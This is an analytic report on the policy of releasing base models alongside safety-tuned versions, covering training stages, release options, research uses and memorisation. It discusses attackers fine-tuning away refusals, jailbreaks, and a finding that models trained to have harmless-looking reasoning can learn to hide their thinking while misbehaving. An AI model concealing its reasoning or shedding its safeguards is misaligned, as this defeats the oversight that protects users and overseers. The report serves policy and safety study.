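# Releasing base models alongside aligned versions: the policy choice and its effects on downstream safety

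## Base models, aligned models and the ways they are released

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to continue many kinds of text, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, the developer trains the same network further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. This produces the *aligned version*, which chatbots use. "Aligned" describes how the developer trained the model, including any safety training, and does not mean that the model is safe.

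Each stage produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters or *weights*. A model has *open weights* if anyone can download that file, run it and change it. A developer can decide separately whether to release each of the two files, and people who work on AI safety disagree about these decisions. Some want both files public, some want the base kept private because it doesn't refuse requests, and some think the decision should depend on what the model can do once its safeguards are removed.

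### Two stages of training

Pretraining starts from an enormous collection of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then checks which token really did come next and nudges the weights so that this token becomes a little more probable. Written out, training lowers the average over all positions $t$ of

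$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the true token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability the network gave it. The penalty is zero when the network was certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, helpfulness or harm. A recipe, a flame war and a chemistry textbook all count the same, token for token, although the developer chooses how much of each goes in.

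DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. Arcee AI, an American start-up, pretrained its model Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens in 33 days, using 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. *Trinity Large*, the company's account of the project, reports a total cost of $20 million for four models over six months, including salaries.

Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which people or other models write example requests with good answers, and the network trains on them with much the same next-token objective as before. Preference training may follow, in which raters compare two answers to the same request and the training pushes the network towards the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks, such as solving a maths problem or fixing broken code, and a scorer rewards the attempts that work. Developers combine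 these steps differently. For V4, DeepSeek first trained specialist models for separate domains, then merged their skills into one network by distillation, in which a student model learns to match its teachers' outputs.

*Safety tuning* is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. It uses the same methods as the rest of post-training. The developer supplies examples in which the right answer is a refusal, or comparisons in which the refusal is marked as the better response.

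If a user asks "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?", an aligned model gives instructions, such as blotting the stain and rinsing it in cold water. A base model continues the text as if the question were the start of a document. On the web, a line like that often opens a forum post, so the base model might add "It's my brother's shirt and he doesn't know I borrowed it", followed by replies from two invented users, one of whom recommends salt. It might also produce five more laundry questions.

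The base model probably still contains the stain advice. To get it, a user can write the beginning of a text that would naturally continue with the answer, or put a few solved questions before the real one. Researchers call the second method few-shot prompting. DeepSeek tests its base models mostly this way, with five solved examples on MMLU (a broad exam of academic knowledge) and 25 on a set of short factual questions.

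Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published scores for both versions of its model Kimi K2, which give a rough idea of what post-training adds. The scores appear in Unsloth's *Kimi K2*, a copy of Moonshot's model card (the fact sheet released with a model). On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, the base scored 26.3% and the aligned version 53.7%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the scores were 48.1% and 75.1%. But on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, the base scored 35.3% and the aligned version 31.0%. Moonshot gave the base worked examples in the prompt, so the conditions differ and small gaps mean little. On these scores, post-training made the model much better at solving problems but did not improve its recall of facts. The model's knowledge, including any harmful knowledge, therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining.

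### Why a base model sometimes refuses

A base model has no refusal policy, because no step of its training rewarded declining a request. It can still sometimes produce "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", because its training data contains sentences like that. People have pasted chatbot transcripts all over the web, and developers now deliberately generate training text with other models. If a prompt looks like the start of a conversation with an assistant, a refusal is one plausible continuation. Because it is only a continuation, rewording the prompt to resemble a manual or a lecture may be enough to make some other text more likely.

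Arcee claims in its model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, that most "base" releases contain some instruction data, and that other developers' bases commonly include "early alignment stages" too. Arcee names no examples, and it had a reason to stress the contrast because it was promoting a checkpoint with neither, but the general claim is plausible. Over 8 trillion of the tokens prepared for Trinity Large were synthetic, meaning that software generated them, mainly by rephrasing existing material (which need not resemble a chat). According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines Lab used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, for its model Inkling. If such data go into pretraining, the habits of one company's assistant can end up in another company's base model.

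None of this measures how often base models refuse requests. Arcee's model cards for its two base checkpoints report scores for knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, but not refusal rates.

### "Base" is a matter of degree

Trinity Large shows how blurred the line between base and aligned models has become, because Arcee published three checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from a single training run. The release began on 27 January 2026, according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), a survey of new open models.

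Arcee saved the TrueBase checkpoint after 10 trillion tokens, with no instruction data and before any annealing. Annealing means gradually lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights, so that the network settles towards the end of pretraining. The Base checkpoint has gone through all 17 trillion tokens and the annealing, and Arcee also extended the amount of text it can process at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000. The third checkpoint, Preview, has had light post-training and can be used for chat.

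On MMLU-Pro, a harder variant of MMLU, TrueBase scores 51.6%, Base 66.0% and Preview 75.2%. TrueBase and Base took the same test with five worked examples, but Preview's score may come from a different set-up. Base scores 17 points higher than TrueBase on a set of competition maths problems (65.2% against 48.2%), but only about two points higher on trivia questions. So the model gained much of what makes it useful late in pretraining, before what Arcee calls post-training began.

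Arcee's own documents are inconsistent about whether the middle checkpoint, Base, was trained on instruction data. The company's blog post describes TrueBase as the only checkpoint without any, which implies that Base has some. But the model card for Base, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, lists its instruction data as "None". Perhaps "None" means only that Arcee ran no separate instruction-tuning stage, while the blog post's description also covers instruction-like documents mixed into the last 7 trillion tokens. Arcee does not explain the discrepancy, although it emphasizes the distinction more than most developers do. Researchers who want to study the effects of raw text alone have even less information about other companies' base models.

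"Base" can also be used more loosely to mean a starting point. Thinking Machines Lab uses it this way when it calls Inkling "a good open-weights base for customization", in a passage that Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, quotes on his blog. The lab had already trained Inkling on instruction-following and agentic tasks (ones where the model acts through tools over many steps), so for release policy Inkling is an aligned version.

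### What a developer can publish

People who build on somebody else's weights are *downstream developers*. They usually use *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a published model on a smaller set of data. Any model they make by changing a published one is a *derivative*, whether its purpose is harmless or harmful. One kind of derivative is the *modified copy*, an aligned version that someone has stripped of its safety tuning and put back online. Modified copies matter especially for the choice between versions, because they mean that withholding the base model does not necessarily keep a model without refusals out of circulation.

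A developer can publish both the base and aligned versions of a model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek with V4, or only the aligned version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Base-only releases were once normal because early language models had no aligned version. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, and did so in stages, publishing the smallest size in February and the largest in November while watching for misuse in between.

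A developer can also offer hosted access, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting outsiders send prompts or, in some cases, fine-tune the model there. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes release as a gradient between fully open and fully closed, and points out that the operator of a hosted model can monitor use, limit it and block an account. The developer has no such control over a copy on someone else's machine. In principle, a developer could give researchers hosted access to a base model without publishing its weights. A developer can also do both, as Thinking Machines Lab did when it published Inkling's weights and hosted the model on its fine-tuning service, Tinker.

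Solaiman and colleagues distinguish a model's availability from people's access to it, which matters for large models because they need expensive hardware. Running Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights are public, takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Inkling at full precision needs two terabytes of memory on such chips. Most people who could download these models therefore use them through a company that rents out the hardware.

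Finally, a developer can publish the weights of neither version. Raschka notes that Alibaba never released the weights of Qwen3-Max, its trillion-parameter model. Meta has also not released the weights of Muse Wonder, which it announced in October 2026. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, gave security and performance as reasons for generally keeping the most advanced technology closed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

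A developer can also reduce or measure the danger before publishing anything, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) touches on the main ways to do so. The lab filtered its training data, partly "to advance safety". In the stricter sense, *data filtering* means leaving selected dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the base model never learns it. The lab also tested variants of Inkling with the refusals suppressed, to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. In *worst-case testing*, the developer goes further and also trains the model for a dangerous task, as a determined attacker might. The lab concluded that Inkling posed no risk of material uplift beyond what existing open-weight models already offer. This is a judgement about *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools.

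| Release | Developer | Date | Versions published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | Base and chat versions | Llama 2 Community License |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | April 2025 | Aligned only | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | Base and aligned | Modified MIT |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | Aligned only | Apache 2.0 |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | January 2026 | TrueBase, Base and lightly post-trained Preview | Apache 2.0 (both bases) |
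| Tiny Aya | Cohere | February 2026 | Base and four tuned versions | Non-commercial |
| DeepSeek V4 (preview) | DeepSeek | Between March and July 2026 | Base and aligned, in two sizes | MIT |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 15 July 2026 | Aligned only | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 27 July 2026 | One set of weights; no base in launch reports | Kimi K3 License |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 15 October 2026 | Aligned; no base in launch reports | Not named in launch reports |

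Qwen3-235B-A22B is the largest Qwen3 model that Alibaba published. The evidence that Alibaba withheld its base model is a footnote on the model card for Kimi K2, where Moonshot explains that it had to compare its own base model with the older Qwen2.5-72B because Alibaba had not released the newer base at the time.

The model card for Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* lists two checkpoint formats, which are the same model stored at different numerical precision. *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), the launch post by Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights, adds a smaller Inkling in the same two formats. Neither the card nor the post lists a base model. Within days, a user asked on *Inkling*'s discussion page whether the lab would release the base weights too.

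It is less certain whether Kimi K3 was released with a base model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, describes a single 1.56-terabyte set of weights under a stricter licence than K2's. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure after shaking up* (2026) reports that the release also includes a technical report and some infrastructure code. Neither account mentions a base model, but an omission in launch coverage is weaker evidence than a developer's own list of checkpoints. The same caution applies to Muse Spark Open. Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) quotes Meta on the model's "strong safeguards", which mark it as an aligned version, and does not mention a base model.

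### Whether bases are becoming rarer

Raschka remarks that "many companies only share their fine-tuned models these days", but he gives no count. He says this in passing, while guessing why Arcee compared its new base model with the older GLM-4.5.

Other small pieces of evidence point the same way. Moonshot had run into a similar shortage of base models for comparison in 2025. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#19)*, a regular round-up of open models, note that the Qwen 3.5 models came in many sizes, "some of them even with base models", and the "even" suggests that a base had become a pleasant surprise. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) lists one base model from July 2025 and two later releases with no new base. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a developer can post-train the same base again and have no new one to publish. Trinity Large, Tiny Aya and DeepSeek V4,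 which is among the largest open models, are clear counterexamples from 2026.

The obvious sources do not give a count of releases that include both base and aligned versions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, but this finding concerns training data rather than which versions were released. The database behind European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry has separate fields for base and final weights, but where the distinction does not apply, its editors copy the final model's entry into the base field. The gpt-oss entry therefore lists "base" weights as available and links to the aligned model, so a count from this database would include a base model that OpenAI never released. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* catalogues 817 models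 from 270 organisations, but that total does not separate base models from the rest.

Raschka follows these releases closely and his impression may well be right, but confirming it would require a proper count. That count would fix a list of developers in advance and record whether each model they released since about 2023 came with a base model. The three most recent models in the table above have no known base model, but the table covers only ten well-known releases, which were not chosen at random.

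Demand may influence whether companies release base models. A snapshot of DeepSeek's V4 collection page shows 2.97 million downloads for the larger aligned model and 11,400 for its base, a ratio of about 260 to one. For the smaller model the ratio is about 145 to one. A company deciding what to publish can see from these figures that very few people will download the base. But download counts are a poor measure of how much a base matters, since a single downstream developer can download it once and build a product that many people use.

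## The case for publishing both versions

Few people download base models, and the argument for publishing them comes mostly from people who build or study models. They include people at Arcee AI, Hugging Face, the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. They argue that an aligned version contains one organisation's decisions about how a model should behave, and that other people need the base model to make their own decisions or to find out how the original ones changed the model.

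Much of the published discussion comes from the Columbia Convening, a series of meetings on openness in AI that Mozilla runs with Columbia University. In February 2024, more than 40 people met to work out what "open" should mean for AI. More than 45 met in San Francisco that November to discuss openness and safety. Staff of Ai2, Hugging Face and EleutherAI helped write the November report, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), though this does not commit their employers to its views.

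EleutherAI and Ai2 have released far more than two versions of some of their models. Basdevant, François and colleagues note in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the report on the February meeting, that EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia project. Ai2 released more than 500 checkpoints with its first OLMo models, along with the training data and code.

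### No single alignment for everyone

The raters who judge a model's answers during post-training bring their own views on alcohol, divorce and how bluntly to deliver bad news. The plural-alignment argument is that no single set of preferences can suit every culture.

In an appendix on unresolved disputes, Basdevant and colleagues discuss whether developers should train base models to follow basic content rules before release. Some opponents argue that there is no "one true correct alignment", and that the world's cultures and views will only be represented in AI if people have access to a range of models. The report presents this as one side's position, not as a conclusion of the meeting. It does list as a point of agreement the weaker claim that models should be more culturally diverse, because too many learn mainly from English.

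François and colleagues argue that nobody can judge whether a system is safe without knowing what it is for, since a school and a hospital would accept very different harms. They compare this with car safety, where a standard can protect only the driver or pedestrians as well. Refusing to discuss lethal doses may suit a homework helper but would hinder a poisons hotline.

All this shows that people need to be able to change a model's behaviour. They may not need a base model to do so, because they can also retrain an aligned version. The argument for releasing the base model depends on whether the first company's tuning still affects an aligned model after retraining, and an experiment described below suggests that it can. But a base model is also shaped by its training data. If it learned mostly from English web pages, anyone who retrains it starts with a model influenced by those pages.

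### Accidents and intent

Basdevant and colleagues also report the argument that alignment protects against accidental harm but not intentional harm. An ordinary user who asks a careless question gets a warning or a refusal, but someone determined to misuse open weights can train the refusals away. If this argument is right, withholding the base model inconveniences honest users and does little to stop attackers.

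François and colleagues similarly distinguish safety, which concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, from security, which concerns deliberate misuse. They think the debate about openness focuses on malicious people and neglects casual abuse, premature deployment and the mistakes of well-meaning developers, which account for many of today's most pressing risks. They mostly propose changes to the system around the model, such as input and output filters, monitoring, and tests for the particular use.

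But the division between accidents and intent leaves out people who mean harm but have little skill. François and colleagues include such users in the scope of their report. A refusal may well stop someone who doesn't know how to retrain a model, though how often it does depends on how easily that person can find a modified copy.

A base model also lacks the protection against accidents that, on this argument, safety tuning provides. François and colleagues point out that companies that serve closed models usually build in filters, while developers who use open models have to assemble their own from tools that often don't work together. A careless developer who builds on a base model starts with even less protection. So the argument supports publishing a base model alongside an aligned version, but not on its own.

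### A start without another company's choices

Suppose a bank wants a model to summarise customer complaints. An aligned version might use a cheerful tone, add disclaimers and be reluctant to repeat the abusive language in some complaints. The bank would have to train those habits away, whereas it could teach a base model only the behaviour it wanted.

When Arcee released TrueBase, an early checkpoint trained without instruction data, the news site VentureBeat argued that companies in heavily regulated industries could audit the model and do their own alignment without inheriting the biases and formatting quirks of a general chat model. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, told VentureBeat that the company had relied on other developers' open models in its work for clients, and that large organisations were unable to use the Chinese ones. Arcee also has a product to promote, and its slogan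 is that it built Trinity "so you can own it".

The article names no company that has aligned TrueBase for itself, which is unsurprising in launch week. A company that tried would have to reproduce a lot of post-training, as the gap between the two versions of Kimi K2 on programming problems suggests, so the benefit goes to builders with the money, data and staff to try.

Arcee and its data supplier chose TrueBase's training text, so VentureBeat also overstates the checkpoint's purity when it calls it "unspoiled". A base model still reflects many of its developer's choices, though fewer than an aligned version does.

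### What researchers learn from having both

Arcee AI offers TrueBase to researchers as "a real baseline to probe, ablate, or just observe" (to ablate is to remove a part and see what changes). The scientific argument is that nobody can tell how post-training changed a model without comparing it to the base version. Recent studies make it possible to check how much researchers gain from a base model and whether they need their own copy of the weights.

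Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the internal workings of base and aligned versions, mainly of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B (the numbers give the models' approximate size in billions of parameters). They wanted to know whether post-training moves the places where a network stores facts. They gave the network a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced its internal state at one layer and one token with the state from a matching true statement about Paris. Then they measured

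$$\log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

where each $P$ is the probability that the model gives that label to the statement. If a swap at one spot pushes the answer towards "TRUE", that spot carries some of the relevant knowledge. Repeating the swap everywhere produces a map of the network. For Llama, the base and aligned maps had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements.

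The network's internal sense of truth also survived post-training. Du and colleagues took the average internal state for true statements and subtracted the average for false ones:

$$t = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

A simple detector can use a direction inside the network to tell true statements from false ones. A detector built from Llama's base model worked about as well on the aligned version as one built from the aligned version itself, with accuracies within four percentage points of each other on all six test sets.

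Refusal was the exception, as the internal patterns that went with it had little in common between the two models. The aligned Llama refused 98% of a sample of 100 harmful requests, while the base model refused 21%. This supports the earlier observation that base models sometimes refuse, but the 21% comes from one model and a crude test that looked for phrases such as "I can't" at the start of a reply. Together the results suggest that post-training leaves most factual knowledge where it was and creates most of the refusal behaviour, which fits the pattern in Kimi K2's scores.

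This study could not have been done through hosted access limited to prompts and replies, because the researchers had to read and overwrite states inside both models. In principle, a developer could build a research service that allows this without anyone downloading the models.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied a cost of post-training, which is that aligned models tend to give much the same answer every time. They used 13 checkpoints of Ai2's Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, and collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. Their main measure turns each answer into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning and takes the average distance between pairs:

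$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\bigr), \qquad K = 16$$

A score of zero means all the answers have the same meaning. The average score fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think, an aligned version that reasons at length before answering, and 0.11 for Instruct, an aligned version that answers directly. The table shows where the variety was lost, as a percentage of the base model's score.

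| Route from the base model | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only (six models) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept nearly all the variety but were much less reliable than Think. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 56% for the base. Given 16 attempts, all of these models solved about 95%. On these problems, post-training mostly made the model reliable at something the base could already do sometimes.

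Losing some of the variety did no harm, because it consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on an instruction-following test. In fiction, the variety among 16 stories written for the same prompt fell from the equivalent of about seven distinct stories to fewer than three. A language model used as a judge still chose the aligned versions' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

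These results give the plural-alignment argument some support. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that touch on contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measure detects narrowing but not which viewpoints disappeared, and a model could vary its answers widely while leaving out whole points of view.

Their data also offer some evidence on whether retraining an aligned version can replace access to the base model. Ai2 started Instruct from the instruction-tuned Think checkpoint rather than the base model. Retraining that checkpoint on data from a wider range of sources brought back a median of 40% of the lost variety, so the earlier tuning may have had effects that broader data did not reverse. But nobody trained the base model directly on the same data as a control, and that run might have lost just as much variety.

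Hosted access would have been enough for most of this study. The measurements needed only generated text, which a hosted base model could supply if it stayed online unchanged. Basdevant and colleagues complain that closed providers withdraw old models, which prevents others from repeating earlier work. But the six models trained by reinforcement learning alone required training access to the base, and the stage-by-stage results required checkpoints from the middle of post-training. If Ai2 had published only one base and one aligned version, outsiders could have seen that variety fell but not when. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of machine-written fiction, uses four checkpoints from one model's training for the same reason. The strongest scientific argument therefore supports releasing intermediate checkpoints as well as the base and aligned versions.

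These models are also small. Neither main study needed the base version of a trillion-parameter model, so a developer could publish the base versions of its smaller models, keep the largest one private and still make this kind of research possible. But findings from small models may not hold for larger ones. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger post-trained models produce less variety than smaller ones, while larger base models do not. Because this effect of post-training grows with size, researchers have reason to study large models in both base and post-trained versions, though this does not show that they need to download them.

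### The July 2026 letter

Much of the technology industry has signed a broader defence of openness, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). This open letter, dated 24 July 2026, urges American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The launch copy, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Arcee AI. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270, including EleutherAI, OpenAI and Google. Constantin had remarked on the absence of OpenAI and Google at launch in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor Ai2 is on the August list.

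The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that many outside teams can find and fix weaknesses in an open model, while a closed model can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

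Many signatories have a stake in the outcome. Shepard (2026), writing in Fortune, observes that wider use of open models would increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the US government from banning or limiting open models. The signatories may still be right about defenders, but the letter gives no data to support its claims about them.

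It defends open weights in general and never mentions base models. OpenAI could sign it without contradicting its decision to publish gpt-oss only in aligned form. The argument about defenders adds little support for releasing base models in particular. An aligned model might refuse too readily when a security team asks it to simulate an attack, and a base model would help with that. But the team also needs a model that follows instructions and uses tools, so an aligned version that refuses less often on security work would probably suit it better.

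### A few skilled users

The hardest objection to publishing both versions is that a small number of skilled people get most of the benefits, even though the weights are available to everyone. A bank's engineers and an interpretability lab can make good use of a base model, but DeepSeek's download figures suggest that most other people can't. Scott Alexander describes the wider trade-off in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, his reply to the July letter. He writes that open weights are the only way for an AI to truly belong to its user, but that they make gatekeeping impossible because anyone can download the model and retrain it to hack. He is neutral on whether governments should restrict them.

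Defenders of base models can answer that a few direct users may serve many indirect ones. A single team could tune a base model for a language that large companies neglect, and millions of people could use the result. This is fair, but it applies equally to misuse, since one skilled person can make a harmful derivative and share it with people who couldn't have made it themselves.

Vetted access would meet part of the objection. Basdevant and colleagues describe gated downloads, where a developer gives part of a model to people it has identified, and research interfaces that let approved outsiders fine-tune it. Either could support much of the research described above. But the developer decides who counts as a researcher, and someone whose work might embarrass the company has to ask it for permission. Hosted access also doesn't help a builder who wants to own the model. The builders' needs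 are therefore the hardest to meet without a public release, and their argument also has the least evidence so far.

The remaining answer is that a public base model adds little danger once the aligned version is public, because anyone with bad intentions can remove the safety tuning from the aligned version. If so, it matters much less that few people benefit, since even a modest benefit could outweigh a very small added risk. The strength of this argument depends on what it takes to remove the tuning and how capable the model remains afterwards. The argument also addresses only the risk added by releasing the base model, so it doesn't justify publishing the aligned version of a model that would be dangerous in either form.

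## The case for publishing only the aligned version

One argument for keeping the base model private applies even if skilled attackers will strip the safety tuning from an open model. Most people who use a model are not attackers, and they use it as it comes, whether through an app or by downloading the weights. On this view, a developer should decide what to publish with those people in mind.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the most useful example of an aligned-only release because the company published detailed documents with it. They contain several premises of the argument, although OpenAI never concludes from them that developers should withhold base models.

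### Defaults and small obstacles

Suppose a small company builds a homework helper without thinking about safety. If it uses an aligned model unchanged, a fourteen-year-old who asks how to lose ten kilos in two weeks will probably be told to see a doctor. If it takes a base model and trains it only to answer homework questions, nobody has taught the model how to handle that request, and it may list ways to skip meals. The student did not choose the model, and because few people change a default, whoever sets it decides what most users get.

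Default refusals may also deter casual misuse. A man who asks on impulse how to get into his ex-partner's email may give up when the model refuses. To continue, he would have to learn that modified copies exist, find one and get it running, and he might lose interest at any step. If half of a thousand such people give up, the refusals have done some good even though the other half get through. But that proportion is a guess, and OpenAI's documents for gpt-oss don't estimate it.

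A third argument concerns responsibility. If a company would not use its base model in its own chatbot because people might come to harm, it is hard to see why it should supply that model for other people's chatbots. Defenders of base models can reply that a base model is a component, and that manufacturers sell many components they would never sell as finished products. But a developer that publishes weights cannot find out who is obtaining them, as a manufacturer of dangerous components often can.

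Strict defaults make a model less useful to harmless users. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Zvi Mowshowitz collected early complaints about gpt-oss, including one from a user who typed lines from "Gangsta's Paradise" and could not get the model to name the song. He thinks stricter defaults make sense for an open model because users have more ways to attack its safeguards.

### What OpenAI published

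On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in two sizes of about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. The company also supplied code for running the models and guides to fine-tuning them, but did not release the base models.

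OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals or "directly optimize for harm", and that OpenAI could not then add new protections or revoke access. OpenAI released the models after gpt-oss stayed below its high-risk threshold in worst-case tests.

The model card also warns that some developers will have to build their own versions of the safeguards OpenAI puts around its hosted models. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss resisted known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) about as well as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model. But it was worse at obeying a developer's standing instructions when a user contradicted them, so developers can rely less on those instructions to block misuse. OpenAI later published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check content against a policy the developer writes,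 but its help pages describe open-weight deployments as "self-managed".

Neither the model card nor the launch announcement gives a reason for withholding the base models or mentions publishing them as an option, so any account of OpenAI's motive is an inference. The documents show that OpenAI expected skilled attackers to remove the refusals and released the weights anyway, so fear of those attackers is unlikely to be the whole reason. Concern for ordinary users would fit the decision better, and so would commercial interest.

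With gpt-oss, OpenAI did not strictly follow the rule that a developer should publish only what it would put in front of users. The model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI chose not to train these chains to look harmless, because its research suggested that a model trained this way can learn to hide its thinking while still misbehaving. The chains can therefore contain harmful language, and OpenAI tells developers not to show them to users unfiltered. It published them partly so that researchers could study them. Supporters of open base models likewise argue that those models are unsuitable for the public but valuable to researchers.

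### Commercial motives

In its public statements about business, OpenAI discusses its open models in general and does not explain why it did not release the base model. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the open models "complementary to the other products that we release" (Fortune, 2025). In its announcement, OpenAI recommends its paid service to developers who need built-in tools or models that handle more than text. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that he expected most people to prefer a convenient service like ChatGPT.

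A United Nations University commentary infers that OpenAI deliberately limited gpt-oss to protect its premium products, and lists trouble with standing instructions among the models' weaknesses. That is possible, but OpenAI writes in the model card that it does not yet know why the models do worse on the test of following such instructions. Nathan Lambert, who works on Ai2's open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, saw the release as an attempt to undercut rivals' paid models. He estimated that running gpt-oss would cost at most a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o4-mini.

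Lambert had expected OpenAI to keep the base models private, and thought this mattered "substantially for researchers". But he also thought the design of these models made them awkward for research, which works best with simpler base models of one to seven billion parameters. By his account, researchers lost less than they would have if OpenAI had withheld a small, simple base model.

Another possible motive for withholding the base model is to protect the training recipe. Mowshowitz worries that rivals, especially in China, will train their own models on gpt-oss's answers and work out OpenAI's methods from them. Withholding the base does little to stop this, because the answers and chains of reasoning come from the aligned version. But it does prevent rivals from comparing the two versions to see what post-training changed, and from trying their own methods on a model that is already pretrained.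 OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train the larger model, which Mowshowitz prices at between $4.2 million and $8.4 million at cloud rates. That would have been a modest saving for a large company, though a start-up might care a great deal about it.

A company could release only the aligned version for purely commercial reasons, and nobody outside OpenAI has shown whether OpenAI did so. A commercial motive would not make the safety argument wrong, but the possibility of one makes OpenAI's decision weak evidence of what it believes about safety.

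### Memorised text

Base models may also be more likely to repeat their training text word for word, which matters if the text is a copyrighted novel or somebody's home address.

The evidence from gpt-oss is slight. Less than two weeks after the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a version of the smaller model that he had retrained to behave like a base model. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the retrained model reproduced passages from three of the six book excerpts he tried. With only six excerpts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 12% to 88%, assuming he picked them at random. The article gives no results for OpenAI's aligned version on the same excerpts, so it cannot show that alignment made a difference. Morris also says he approximated the original base model's behaviour but did not recover its weights.

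Two studies of Meta's Llama 3.1 make the comparison properly, since Meta published both versions. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, measured how much of a book a model could reproduce:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{words of the book that fall in a matching run of five or more words}}{\text{all words in the book}}$$

They added up matches across many generated passages and excluded phrases already in the prompt. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) used nine books from Project Gutenberg, a library of works mostly out of copyright. They gave the model 500 tokens of a book and compared the next 30 tokens it generated with those in the book, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1.

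| Study | Test | Base | Aligned | Aligned, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B, coverage of a book | Up to 92.0% | 10.5–24.5% | 49.7–80.3% |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, median overlap for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 1.0 | Close to 0 | About 0.9 |

A run of five words can be an ordinary phrase, so 92% coverage does not mean that the model reproduced 92% of a book in order. But the base model's longest run was 2,680 words, which cannot be a coincidence. Two of the nine books that Ma and colleagues tested also serve as a check, because they reached Project Gutenberg only after Meta had finished collecting its training data. The base model scored poorly on both.

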